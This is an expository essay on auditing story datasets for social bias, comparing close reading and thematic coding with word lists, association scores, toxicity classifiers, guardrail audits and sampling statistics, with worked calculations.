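The narrator of *The Lazy Workman* says the man is "actually just watching TV and listening for his boss' car". "Actually" contrasts what he is doing with what he ought to be doing, and "just" makes it sound idle. He listens for the car, so he is worried about being caught. Three codes would cover this: "avoids work", "fears being caught" and, once he turns off the television, "deceives employer". The title should get a code too, because "lazy" there is the writer's own judgment and not a character's opinion, as it would be if the foreman said it.

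A reader then codes the other stories in the same way.

| Story | Detail | Possible codes |
|---|---|---|
| *The Lazy Workman* | Worker watches television and pretends to be busy | avoids work; deceives employer |
| *Mario Batali Fan Does Not like to Work* | Contractor plans to fool his client | avoids work; deceives employer |
| *Bob's Log Stardate 9.28.21* | Bob reports a squatter to the owner | intruder; owner needs protecting |
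| *A Job Not Finished* | Thieves or homeless people may get in | intruder; property at risk |
| *The New Office* | Manager's questions delay the workers | woman in charge obstructs; willing workers |
| *We Couldn't Have Done It Without Diane* | Crew takes a small tree to every job and works better for it | willing workers; pride in work |

"Avoids work" and "deceives employer" occur together twice, which suggests a theme such as "builders cheat unless someone is watching". But other entries in the table count against it. Diane's crew wants to do its best, and the workers in *The New Office* would have finished if their manager had left them alone. *The New Office* is therefore evidence of a stereotype about women but against one about builders. An honest reader would report the theme with these exceptions, or narrow it.

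A reader could also group the same codes differently. The workman, the contractor, the squatter and the homeless people all threaten somebody who owns the building or pays for it. "People without property are a risk to people with it" would be a theme in Braun and Clarke's stricter sense, because a single idea connects its codes. "Encoding narrative biases" is closer to a topic summary, since an unread poster and a lazy builder have little in common beyond the word "bias". Both groupings fit the same stories, and the stories alone don't determine which one a reader should use.

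### The proposed remedies

Halperin and Lukin want researchers to read every input critically, but they don't propose to solve bias. They doubt that a story can be told neutrally, and want designers to recognise biases and even use them creatively. Their practical advice is fairly conventional. They recommend collecting several stories for each set of images, recruiting a more diverse group of authors, and choosing images from more languages and cultures. They also recommend marking problematic stories, either to show a model what to avoid or to remove them from future datasets.

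Collecting several stories per sequence helps readers, who can compare what different people made of the same pictures. It helps a model less if all five writers think builders are lazy, so the advice to recruit different authors matters more when the stories are used for training.

Removing stories is the most awkward remedy because the harm comes from repeatedly portraying builders as lazy, not from any single portrayal. A curator who deletes individual stories therefore needs to know how common the pattern is, which Halperin and Lukin do not report.

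### What the study leaves open

They write that storytellers "repeatedly" cast construction workers as not working hard enough, and describe two stories in which this happens. If those are the only cases among the fifty stories that came from the robot images, the rate is 4%, but ten cases would make it 20% and give a developer much more reason to worry. For gender, they describe two portraits of women, one unflattering and one flattering, which do not establish a pattern in either direction. It would also help to know how the same writers treated managers who were men.

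Braun and Clarke do not require a count before calling something a theme. But they warn against "anecdotalism", in which a researcher turns one or a few instances into a pattern, and they question whether phrases like "many participants" are informative. An audit that claims to have found a harmful association needs some idea of how often it recurs. Halperin and Lukin released the stories publicly, so anyone can count how often an association appears in them.

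It is also unclear whose biases these are, because the researchers had no demographic data to report. They asked every worker to fill in a demographic survey but could not enforce this on Amazon's platform. They recruited only from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. They now recommend using a platform designed for representative samples.

Halperin and Lukin found no racial bias, but believe they would have found some if they had used more images with people. They had removed photographs that clearly showed people, to protect the privacy of the people in them. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the robot images contain no people and writers still put lazy men, a nagging woman and homeless intruders in the building. They could have invented racial stereotypes just as freely. Perhaps they left race unstated, as short stories often do, and a picture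 of a face would have prompted them to mention it. The landscape stories also come close to being about race, though Halperin and Lukin discuss them under viewpoint.

Finally, they tested what people write but did not train a model on the stories. They assume, on the principle of "garbage in, garbage out", that a system trained on carefully collected and filtered stories is more likely to behave well.

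### Would a second reader agree?

Two people can read the workman's story closely and still interpret it differently. One may see contempt for manual workers, while the other may see a farce in which the audience shares the man's secret, listens for the car with him, and half hopes he gets away with it.

Researchers who want to know how often two readers agree usually calculate Cohen's kappa. Simple percentages can mislead, because two people who both answer "harmless" nearly every time will agree often, even if neither has read a word. Kappa corrects for this:

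kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which readers would agree if each gave every answer as often as they actually did but assigned the answers at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals chance agreement.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, provide real figures from an audit of content filters. Two linguistics students read the same 500 sentences from the web and decided separately whether to remove each one. They agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

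(0.85 − 0.46) ÷ (1 − 0.46) = 0.39 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 0.72

So the students would have agreed on about 361 of the 500 sentences by chance, and they actually agreed on 425. That is 64 more than chance, out of a possible 139, and 64 ÷ 139 is again 0.46. This is moderate agreement by a common rule of thumb.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of where the students disagreed. Suppose that both wanted to remove the same share of sentences. A chance agreement of 72% then means that each kept about five in six and removed about one in six, because

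(5/6)² + (1/6)² = 26/36 ≈ 0.72.

Each student wanted to remove one in six sentences, or about 83. Since they disagreed on 75 sentences, they must have agreed to remove about 46. Of the roughly 121 sentences that at least one student wanted to remove, both wanted to remove only 38%. Their overall agreement of 85% is higher because most of it concerns sentences that neither student wanted to remove.

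These sentences were harder than average because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many that automated systems had disagreed on. They also say that two annotators are too few to show how judgements of harm differ between cultures and groups. However, deciding whether to remove a sentence is simpler than deciding what a story implies about builders.

Nobody can do this calculation for Halperin and Lukin, who settled their themes in conversation and published no agreement statistic. In conversation, one reader can quickly correct another who, for example, missed the title of *The Lazy Workman*. But the more confident reader may also prevail, and outsiders can't tell how much the two disagreed at first.

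### Measurement or interpretation

In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke object to the common view that the missing statistic is simply a defect. They criticise editors, reviewers and authors who promote measures of coding reliability as a universal requirement. They now divide thematic analysis into three families. In the coding reliability family, several people apply the same codes and the researchers check how well they match. Codebook approaches are more loosely organised around a list of codes. In the reflexive family, which includes their own method, the purpose is the analyst's interpretation.

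Braun and Clarke base their argument on the view that researchers generate themes rather than find them in the data, so themes reflect the researcher's training, values and assumptions. They renamed the phase once called "searching for themes" because "searching" implied that the themes were already there. If they are right, a second reader who produces different themes has not made a mistake. A low kappa would show only that the readers are not interchangeable, and the method does not assume that they are. The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions* about the method includes a question on why its developers do not advocate multiple coders or tests of reliability.

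*Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding* is more favourable to such tests. It acknowledges the objection that coders cannot reach impartial agreement, especially in inductive studies, but advises researchers to seek external reliability where it suits their method. Sultana and colleagues describe a common practice between these positions, in which several people develop themes independently and then combine them to make the interpretation more valid and reliable.

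The dispute is easier to settle for an audit than for qualitative research in general, because an audit involves two separate jobs. The first is interpretation, in which a reader proposes a pattern, such as people without property appearing as a threat to people with it. It helps if another reader proposes a different pattern. The second job is measurement, in which readers count how many of the 100 stories fit the pattern. If one reader counts five and another counts twenty, the number is useless until they find out why. Braun and Clarke say that researchers can't coherently blend the families of thematic analysis, but an auditor can do the two jobs one after the other. The first readers propose patterns and define them, then new readers independently apply the definitions to the same stories and report their agreement.

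Even if the readers agree, they may not be right, since people from similar backgrounds can share a blind spot. Sultana and colleagues borrow the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase "view from nowhere" for the neutral standpoint that annotators lack. Even choosing the best ending for a story depends on the annotator's values and circumstances. A builder or a person who has slept in an unfinished house might object to details in the robot stories that academics overlook, or laugh at ones that academics find offensive. Sultana and colleagues recommend involving the stories' writers in designing a dataset and keeping annotators' disagreements as part of the data. The dataset could then include both judgements of a disputed story, and a developer could decide how cautious to be.

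### Combining reading with a statistical check

Researchers can also test a reading by comparing it with a calculation over the whole dataset. Cech, Wegen and colleagues (2024), in *Standardness Clouds Meaning*, propose this for standard datasets, which researchers use repeatedly to compare their systems. They object that people trust these datasets because they are famous. They reviewed fifteen papers that used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of almost 20,000 messages from online discussion groups in the 1990s, and found that none examined whether it suited the purpose.

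Cech and colleagues begin with close reading and coding. In the dataset they examined, each message is labelled with the group it came from, and models are trained to predict that label from the text. They read 100 messages labelled "alt.atheism" and judged that only 26 were about atheism. One message was an argument about the causes of depression. It came from a longer thread that had discussed atheism, but the dataset does not include that context. A model that predicts the label perfectly has therefore learned to recognise which group a message came from, and may have learned little about atheism.

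Cech and colleagues next checked the finding against all the messages. They used software that described each message by its vocabulary and drew a map on which similar messages should lie close together. If the label stood for a coherent subject, its messages would form a cluster, but they were scattered. The message about depression was more than 200 times as far from an introductory article on atheism as that article's nearest neighbour was. Cech and colleagues insist on reading the messages before looking at the map, so that it cannot influence what the reader notices.

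They repeated the procedure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with better results. All 100 zeros they inspected were recognisable, and the zeros formed a tight cluster on the map. One oddly shaped zero landed among the sevens, but looking at the image showed that the map was misleading, an example of how reading and calculation can correct each other.

Cech and colleagues admit that the reading takes time and depends on a clear idea of the concept. Flattening complex data into a map also distorts it. Their own coding is open to dispute too. They call the atheism group's welcome notice for new readers unconnected with atheism, but it lists an introduction to atheism among its articles, so a second reader might well have coded it the other way.

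Another weakness of the map for stories is that it groups texts by vocabulary, while narrative bias often lies in who gets blamed. *The Lazy Workman* and the story of Diane's crew both involve builders, tools and an unfinished room, so they could easily end up side by side, although one writer despises the workers and the other admires them.

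## What does reading find that automated statistics miss?

Mapping texts by vocabulary is only one way to examine stories with software. Researchers also search for offensive words, for things that keep appearing together, and for the verbs and adjectives that writers attach to women and men. These methods cover far more text than anyone can read. What they overlook is easiest to see in a single story, such as this invented one:

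> Every winter Dr Anand gave a coat to the homeless man outside the station. This year she also gave him her spare key, because of the snow. On Friday the silver was gone, and so was he. "You have a good heart," her husband said, changing the lock. She now uses the station's other entrance.

The writer casts the man as a thief, though nobody in the story uses the word. We learn why Dr Anand gave him the key but not why he took the silver, and he has no name and no lines. The husband's compliment to Dr Anand is ironic, since he means she was a fool. The writer makes her suffer for trusting the man, which implies that trusting such people is a mistake.

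### Word lists

The simplest method checks a text against a list of forbidden words and usually flags it if it contains even one. This takes little computation, and anyone can check why a text was flagged. The story about Dr Anand has no slurs or obscenities, so a list of such words would not flag it.

Word lists also remove a lot of text that they shouldn't. The list used to filter the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus was written to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the documents it excluded into 50 clusters by vocabulary (*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, 2021). Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

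The researchers then used software to estimate which variety of English each document was written in. The list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Filtering a story corpus this way could remove much of its Black characters' dialogue in African American English. The list was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation. When the researchers read a small sample of these, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be harmless. Most of the sample was therefore rightly removed, but the list had also removed discussions of marriage and dating.

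What gets flagged also depends on the list. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied two lists to samples of web text. The Shutterstock list mostly matched sexual words, while a version of the HateBase hate speech list mostly matched "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". A list containing "married to" would flag many love stories and still pass the story about Dr Anand.

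A slur can be harmless in context. The annotation guidelines for *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, give the example "My classmates always called me a queer, I guess they were right!" A bully could use the same word to hurt someone, and a word list would treat both uses alike.

### Association scores

An association score measures how strongly two things are linked, using counts of how often they occur separately and together. The usual score is pointwise mutual information (PMI).

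Take an invented corpus of 10,000 stories. A homeless character appears in 200 of them, a theft in 500, and both in 40. If the two were unrelated, we would expect both in 0.02 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 10 stories. The actual number is four times that, and PMI expresses the ratio as a number of doublings:

PMI = log₂(0.004 ÷ (0.02 × 0.05)) = log₂ 4 = 2

A score of 0 would mean no association, and a negative score would mean that the two appear together less often than chance predicts.

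PMI doesn't measure how much evidence there is for an association. Suppose only one story in the corpus has a beekeeper, and it also has a theft. The score for beekeepers and theft is log₂ 20, or about 4.3, which is more than double the score for homeless people. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) show in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* that a bias score based on PMI is close to an odds ratio, for which statisticians can calculate a margin of error. In the invented corpus, the odds of a theft are 40 to 160 in stories with a homeless character and 460 to 9,340 in the rest. The first odds are about 5.1 times the second, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 7.3, so coincidence is a poor explanation for the 40 stories.

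The score still doesn't show who stole from whom. PMI would be the same if homeless characters were the victims in all 40 stories. The result also depends on how the auditor detects a theft. Software that searched for "stole", "thief" and "theft" would not count Dr Anand's story, although it is a clear example of the association.

Most importantly, the count confirms the link only after someone has thought to look for that pair. Software could score every pair, but 2,000 features form about two million pairs, and a 5% significance test would pick out about 100,000 of them even if none were truly associated. A stricter test would remove most of the false ones but leave a long list of real associations, such as nurses with hospitals, and someone would have to decide which of them demean anyone. Someone would also have to choose the 2,000 features, and probably wouldn't think to include "property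 owner needs protecting" without first reading some stories.

Dodge and colleagues used PMI, an association score, to find which identities the word list removed most. They also found that 73.2% of the emotionally toned words were positive in paragraphs that mentioned Jewish people, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs that mentioned Arab people. The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so its size depends partly on which sites a developer collects from.

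Some association scores use word embeddings instead of direct counts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, computed from the words that tend to surround it. "Housemaid" and "thief" can have similar embeddings without ever sharing a sentence, if writers use both near words like "silver" and "drawer". *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) calls such measures second-order because they compare the words' surroundings. These measures can pick up indirect links, but their scores are hard to trace back to particular passages, and Valentini and colleagues criticise this lack of transparency. With a direct count, an auditor can pull out the 40 stories and read them.

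### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier scores a sentence or document, usually by estimating the probability that it is abusive. Pysentimiento, used in the LAION audits, is one example. Developers train classifiers on texts that people have labelled, so a classifier can respond to combinations of words and may catch an insult that contains no forbidden word.

Developers still use classifiers to clean training data. *Apertus* (2025), an open language model project, trained one for each of nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. A fixed percentage is a strange rule because it removes as large a share from a language with little abusive text as from one with a lot. The labels behind these classifiers covered violence, abuse, and bias about race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, and ability. They did not cover poverty or occupation, so the homeless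 man at the station and the lazy builders in the robot stories would not fit any of the categories.

Even if someone added a category for poverty, Dr Anand's story would be hard to classify because its most hostile line is worded as a compliment. A classifier might learn to recognise that kind of irony from enough labelled stories, but such tools are trained mostly on online comments and posts.

Classifiers also disagree with each other. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three of them over the same web text, and only 35.8% of the sentences flagged by one were also flagged by another. They compared these classifiers with the two word lists and two "quality" filters, which remove documents that differ too much from a chosen model of good writing. To see whose mentions were removed, they counted mentions of real people whose gender and origin are listed in Wikidata, a public database.

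All five lists and classifiers removed mentions of women at the highest rate. The Shutterstock list, for instance, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. The quality filters removed mentions of men more often. They also removed much more overall, between 11% and 45% of mentions depending on the filter and the group. So when a group is missing from a corpus, the cause may be a quality filter more than a toxicity filter. Quality filtering also didn't make the text much safer. The filter modelled on web pages recommended by Reddit users discarded 45% of sentences but kept 69% of those that the lists and classifiers flagged as harmful.

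These figures cover only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, so an unnamed cleaner in a short story would not be counted, whichever filter removed her.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

The two linguistics students who disagreed about 75 of 500 sentences took part in a larger audit. Stranisci and colleagues picked out references to people's gender or regional origin in 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl. They tested four filters, which developers use to clean data before training, and three guardrail models, which check a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use.

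Two of the filters were the HateBase and Shutterstock word lists. The other two were classifiers, one from the developers of Dolma, an open training corpus, and the other, HateBERT, trained on text from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and a research model called MD-Judge. For each group, the table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning it that each system flagged.

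| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBase (filter) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Shutterstock (filter) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Dolma (filter) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT (filter) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
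| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

The guardrails and the Shutterstock filter, a list of sexual words, flag marginalised groups too often. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters do, but the other three show small differences or none, and HateBase flagged transgender people less often than cisgender people. The Shutterstock list and the guardrails also tended to flag the same sentences. The list agreed moderately well with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard (kappa about 0.5), even though these are fairly sophisticated models.

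Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only for the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. The 99.3% means that when any of the four filters flagged a sentence mentioning Central Americans, Shutterstock almost always flagged it too. It does not mean that Shutterstock would delete nearly every mention of Central Americans from the web. Many of the flagged sentences may have come from sexual advertisements, in which case the list flagged them because of the advertising, not the nationality.

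The audit also looked for harm that the filters had missed. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, MD-Judge put 2,948 (a little over 1%) in its category for representation and toxicity, the kind of harm that most of the filters are supposed to catch. But these classifications come from one model, and nobody checked all 2,948 by hand.

There is good reason to doubt some of the automated flags. The students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. One wrongly flagged sentence praised a "blonde baby dyke" and a drag queen as the most compelling characters. These percentages are not general error rates, because the sample deliberately overrepresents sentences on which the systems disagreed and only two people judged it. The sentences also came from web pages instead of stories, and an isolated sentence has no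 plot to confirm or undermine it.

The students could also explain what harm might result from keeping or removing a sentence. A toxicity score does not measure the harm of removal. Researchers grouped the students' explanations. For sex work, they counted 41 sentences to remove for treating women as merchandise, and 22 to keep because removing them would make sex workers invisible. For practical information, such as how a doctor examines a wart, they counted 76 to keep.

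Human readers can make mistakes too. All four filters passed an advertisement that begins "I am a young woman of high level for a courteous, respectful man". The audit lists it as racialised objectification, and one student said it sexualised people "on a racial base". Yet the sentence as printed doesn't mention race. The student may have inferred a racial meaning from similar advertisements, or may have read too much into this one.

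### Counting what characters do

Fiction researchers have developed methods that count characters' actions and the words writers use to describe them. *Shirtless and Dangerous* (Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein, 2016) applied one to 1.8 billion words from about 600,000 stories on Wattpad, a site where amateurs publish fiction.

Their software analysed the grammar of each sentence. From "she ruined him utterly", it extracted the verb "ruin" with a female subject. It collected 42 million such actions and 4.3 million adjectives applied to male or female characters. Online workers sorted the 2,000 most common verbs and adjectives into categories such as "violent", "submissive" and "domestic", for a total of $630. The researchers then compared how often each category described male and female characters, adjusting for male pronouns being 1.24 times as common as female ones.

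The results matched conventional gender stereotypes. Words for strength were associated more with men (odds of 2.02), and words for weakness (1.73), submissiveness (1.66) and childishness (1.54) more with women. Most of these patterns held in every genre. Male and female authors used the stereotypes so similarly that a statistical model given the stereotype counts correctly predicted an author's gender only 53% of the time. Few people would have discovered this similarity by reading, because they would have had to keep track of thousands of stories by men and thousands by women.

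Category totals can mislead an auditor who doesn't check the individual words. Words in the "beautiful" category were slightly more common for men, with odds of 1.06, but writers applied the word "beautiful" itself to women far more often, with odds of 3.3. Men's score came from other words in the category, such as "dreamy", "cute" and "hot".

Fast and colleagues acknowledge that counting by sentence ignores the surrounding story. In their example, a woman who dies after leading a rebellion conveys something different from a submissive beauty who dies, but both add one to the count for "she dies". Similarly, in Dr Anand's story, the software would record that "she" gives something and that "she" uses something, but almost nothing about the man's part in the plot, because he is the subject of hardly any verb. The software also compares men with women, and would need different rules to compare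 people with and without homes.

### Inferring motives and traits

The next step was to have software infer what a story implies about its characters. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (Huang, Brahman and colleagues, 2021) starts from the difference between "women can't park" and a scene in which a man, unasked, guides a woman into a parking space. The scene implies the same thing without using insulting words.

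They worked with ROCStories, along with new stories that a version of GPT-2 wrote from the same titles. One story is about Tina, who cooks spaghetti for her boyfriend. It turns out disgusting, but he eats it all to spare her feelings. The analysis had four main steps:

1. Software found every mention of each character, including pronouns. The character with the most mentions counted as the protagonist, and "she" or "he" determined the gender.
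2. It replaced the names and mentions with neutral labels, so Tina became "Protagonist".
3. A program called COMeT, trained to make everyday inferences, suggested what each sentence implied. From the cooking, it inferred that the protagonist was friendly and wanted to feed someone, and that the other character was grateful.
4. The researchers compared these inferences with word lists for intellect, appearance, power, emotion and motive.

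In both the human-written and machine-written stories, men scored higher on intellect and women scored higher on appearance. Women's motives more often involved family and the body, while men's more often involved money and power. Measuring these differences is much closer to what a reader does than searching for slurs. The method took its word lists for appearance and power from earlier counts by Fast and colleagues.

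One of the tests is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. Using COMeT's inferences, a classifier correctly guessed the protagonist's gender in 68% of the machine-written stories it was tested on, which the researchers took as a sign of significant implicit bias. But 3,619 of the 5,697 protagonists whose gender they could identify were men. If the test stories had the same mix, always guessing "man" would have been right 64% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that COMeT may also have introduced its own biases.

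The method would do little with Dr Anand's story, because she is the protagonist and the person the story demeans is the man. The software would generate inferences about her kindness and include him mainly as somebody her actions affect. Homeless people in the robot stories mostly weren't protagonists either, so a method restricted to protagonists would miss them too.

These systems are old. Huang and Brahman's team published in 2021, the same year that *Let Your Characters Tell Their Story* tested whether software could use a plot summary to work out which character an anonymous description referred to. The best model was right 83% of the time and people 92%. In 2024 a different team, Huang and colleagues, applied COMeT to 272,600 human stories from WritingPrompts. They warned that fixed word lists ignore a word's different senses and that nobody had checked the scores for whole stories.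 Since then, researchers have begun asking general language models directly who solves the problem in a story or who helps whom.

Even a better automated system needs an auditor to choose what it should measure. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) compared comics and storyboards in which a truck driver or an optometrist fails to help. The truck driver fails through confusion or incompetence, while the optometrist is too busy. If an auditor recorded only who failed to help, the two would look equal. The researchers noticed the difference by examining the reasons in the storyline. Now that they have described it, an auditor could ask a model to label the reason for every failure in a large corpus.

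### What counting does better

Despite these faults, only counting can establish prevalence, the share of texts that show a pattern. It also corrects for a reader's tendency to remember the most vivid villains.

Automated statistics can detect differences far too small for a reader to notice. In the human WritingPrompts stories, female protagonists scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than male ones for words about appearance. If the scores follow a bell curve and we pick one story of each kind at random, the one with the female protagonist would score higher about 54% of the time. For intellect, male protagonists scored 0.04 standard deviations higher, so their story would score higher about 51% of the time. Both gaps were statistically significant because the collection was so large, although one as small as the second may not matter much.

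Counts are also the only way to show that a difference is consistent. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) examined gender differences in children's stories written by language models. The rates of words about agency, such as ability and assertiveness, differed by only about 6–11%, depending on the narrator. But the overall difference went in the same direction for all 12 narrators and all 35 countries named in the prompts, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one prompt. It did reverse for some combinations of model and country.

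Finally, other people can repeat a count. The same software run on the same corpus should give the same number, and a developer can run it again when the corpus grows. This works only while the software remains available. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that developers used for models including Google's Gemini, will close after 31 December 2026, according to its website. Researchers who relied on it will then be unable to rerun their measurements. A word list may have other defects, but it can be saved in a text file and reused without depending on an outside service.

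### From a reading to a count and back

*Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) used both approaches on the same 594 stories. Three language models wrote the stories, which covered everyday subjects such as online banking and making friends. A third of the prompts asked for a story for an older adult, a third for a younger adult, and a third simply for a person. A fourth model coded every story, and human readers thematically analysed some of the stories about older and younger adults.

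Older protagonists were coded as solving the main problem themselves in 46% of their stories, and younger ones in 57%. The difference was not statistically significant, so an auditor with only that figure might have concluded that the stories treated the two groups about the same. The readers noticed the sentence that became the paper's title. It praises Margaret, but "despite her age" implies that a woman her age would normally not want a change. A count of positive and negative words might well rate the sentence positive. Another character learned to present with confidence "without apologizing for her age", which also treats age as something that might need an apology.

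Counting revealed a pattern that those readers could not have found. The readers had left out the stories with no specified age, and in these the protagonist's median age was 30. Only 6% of the protagonists were between 40 and 59. A single story about a 30-year-old is fine, and the problem appears only across many stories. Reading is therefore better for finding what a story leaves out, such as the homeless man's reasons, while counting is better for finding who is missing from the collection.

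The two methods work best when auditors alternate between them. Once a reader has noticed "despite her age", an auditor can search a large corpus for that phrase and similar ones, such as "at her age" and "still sharp". Some matches will be innocent, as when a doctor says that a patient's blood pressure is normal for her age. The auditor can read a sample of the matches to see how many fit the pattern, and some stories without a match to see what the search missed, then improve the search and count again.

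The same procedure would make the score of 2 for homelessness and theft much more informative. The auditor would first read the 40 stories that have both. Suppose the homeless character is the thief in 30 of them and the victim in 10. The harmful pattern would cover 30 of the 200 stories with a homeless character, or 15%, and the auditor would next check how often characters with homes steal. The auditor should also read some of the other 160 stories, because a software search for words like "stole" would have left Dr Anand's story among them.

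## How much of a corpus can people read, and what can a sample show?

At 15 minutes a story, one auditor would need a working week to closely read the other 160 stories, and 2,500 hours, or more than a year, to read all 10,000 in that invented corpus. Most real training corpora are larger.

### How long reading takes

ROCStories is a convenient test because its stories are so short. The University of Rochester's *Story Cloze Test and ROCStories Corpora* page lists 98,159 of them in the latest release. Assume that a reader needs 15 minutes to read a story closely, code it and write a note, and works 2,000 hours a year. Then:

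98,159 × 0.25 hours ≈ 24,500 hours ≈ 12 working years

Twelve people could therefore finish in a year. Coding and note-taking would take up nearly all of that time, since a five-sentence story takes only seconds to read. If the average story has 50 words, one person could read the whole collection, without coding or taking notes, in about 330 hours, or two months of full-time work.

Reading speed is an easier starting point for larger collections. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults silently read English fiction at an average of 260 words a minute and non-fiction, which has longer words, at 238, so 250 is a fair assumption for mixed text. Most people read fiction at between 200 and 320 words a minute. Speed-reading training would not help much, because nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss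 of understanding.

At 250 words a minute, a person can read 15,000 words an hour and 30 million in a working year. Developers usually measure corpora in tokens, the words and pieces of words that software splits text into. By a common rule of thumb, an English token is about three quarters of a word. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, puts the model's training text at about 12.5 trillion tokens, or more than 15 trillion when counted by the method used for comparable models. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 12 trillion for another model.

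| Text | Words | Time for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| ROCStories, at 50 words a story | 5 million | 2 months |
| A collection of 100 million words | 100 million | 3.3 years |
| Training text for one of Roland and So's BERT models | 2 billion | 67 years |
| A corpus of 15 trillion tokens | 11.25 trillion | 375,000 years |

The last figure is somewhat too high for an audit of stories. Token counts include text that a model trained on more than once. Solar Open 2, for example, trained for another trillion tokens on the best part of its corpus. These corpora also contain computer code and mathematics, which have no characters. But even if stories made up only 1% of the text, one person would need 3,750 years to read them.

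Money is a less absolute obstacle than time. Halperin and Lukin paid their story writers the equivalent of $10–15 an hour. At that rate, the full 375,000 years of reading, or 750 million hours, would cost between $7.5 billion and $11 billion. That would pay for one person to read each text once, without taking notes.

### What a random sample can show

Auditors can avoid most of this work by reading a random sample. Suppose a pattern occurs in a share p of the texts. A randomly chosen text lacks it with probability 1 − p, and n such texts all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting the pattern at least once is therefore

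1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a pattern occurs in one text per thousand, a random sample of 100 texts has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one example. An auditor would have to read about 3,000 texts to raise that chance to 95%.

The formula does not include the size of the corpus. As long as the sample is only a small part of the whole, 3,000 texts are as informative about a corpus of a billion stories as about one of 100,000. People can therefore learn something about a corpus that is too large for anyone to read in full.

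In a very large corpus, a pattern can occur many times and still be too rare to find by reading a random sample. Suppose a corpus has ten billion documents, and one in a million accuses cleaners of theft. There are 10,000 such documents, but an auditor would have to read about three million documents, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding one.

Fine-tuning data is much easier to sample. In the *Story Imprinting* experiment, 100 of the 6,000 training stories contained harmful advice, or one in 60. A random sample of about 180 stories would have a 95% chance of including at least one, and someone could read the sample closely in 45 hours. The reader would still have to notice that the advice was bad, and the researchers had deliberately made it subtle.

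The formula assumes that readers recognise the pattern every time it appears. A reader who notices it only half the time is in effect looking for a pattern half as common, and needs to read 6,000 texts instead of 3,000.

### When the sample contains nothing

An auditor who finds no examples can still put a limit on how common the pattern is. The usual limit is the prevalence at which an empty sample would occur only 5% of the time:

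(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, describe a corpus they assembled for training models in Dutch and English. They used software to replace personal information in it, then checked 100 documents by hand and found nothing that the software had missed. They rightly warn that some personal information may remain. By what statisticians call the rule of three, finding no misses in 100 documents means the software could still have missed something in up to 3% of documents. The corpus includes more than 750,000 court rulings, and 3% of those would be over 22,000.

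Halperin and Lukin's failure to find racial bias in 100 stories is weak evidence for the same reason. Their upper limit is above 3%, because 73 people wrote the stories about just twenty sets of pictures. Stories by the same writer or about the same pictures tend to be similar, so they provide less information than 100 unrelated stories would.

### One sighting is not a pattern

A reader who meets one thieving homeless man in 3,000 stories has little reason to remember him or see him as part of a theme. One case in 3,000 is also compatible with a true rate from about one in 540 to one in 118,000. To recognise a pattern they don't already know about, readers probably have to meet it several times. The table uses five as an arbitrary threshold.

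| Prevalence | Chance of at least one case in 100 texts | Texts for a 95% chance of one case | Texts for a 95% chance of five cases | Close reading needed for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 300 | 910 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 3,000 | 9,150 | 14 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 30,000 | 91,500 | 11 years |

Five cases may still not amount to a harmful association, because other characters might steal just as often. Suppose homeless characters steal in 15% of the stories they appear in, and characters with homes in 5% of theirs. An auditor might want an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard significance test. The number of stories needed from each group is about

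7.84 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

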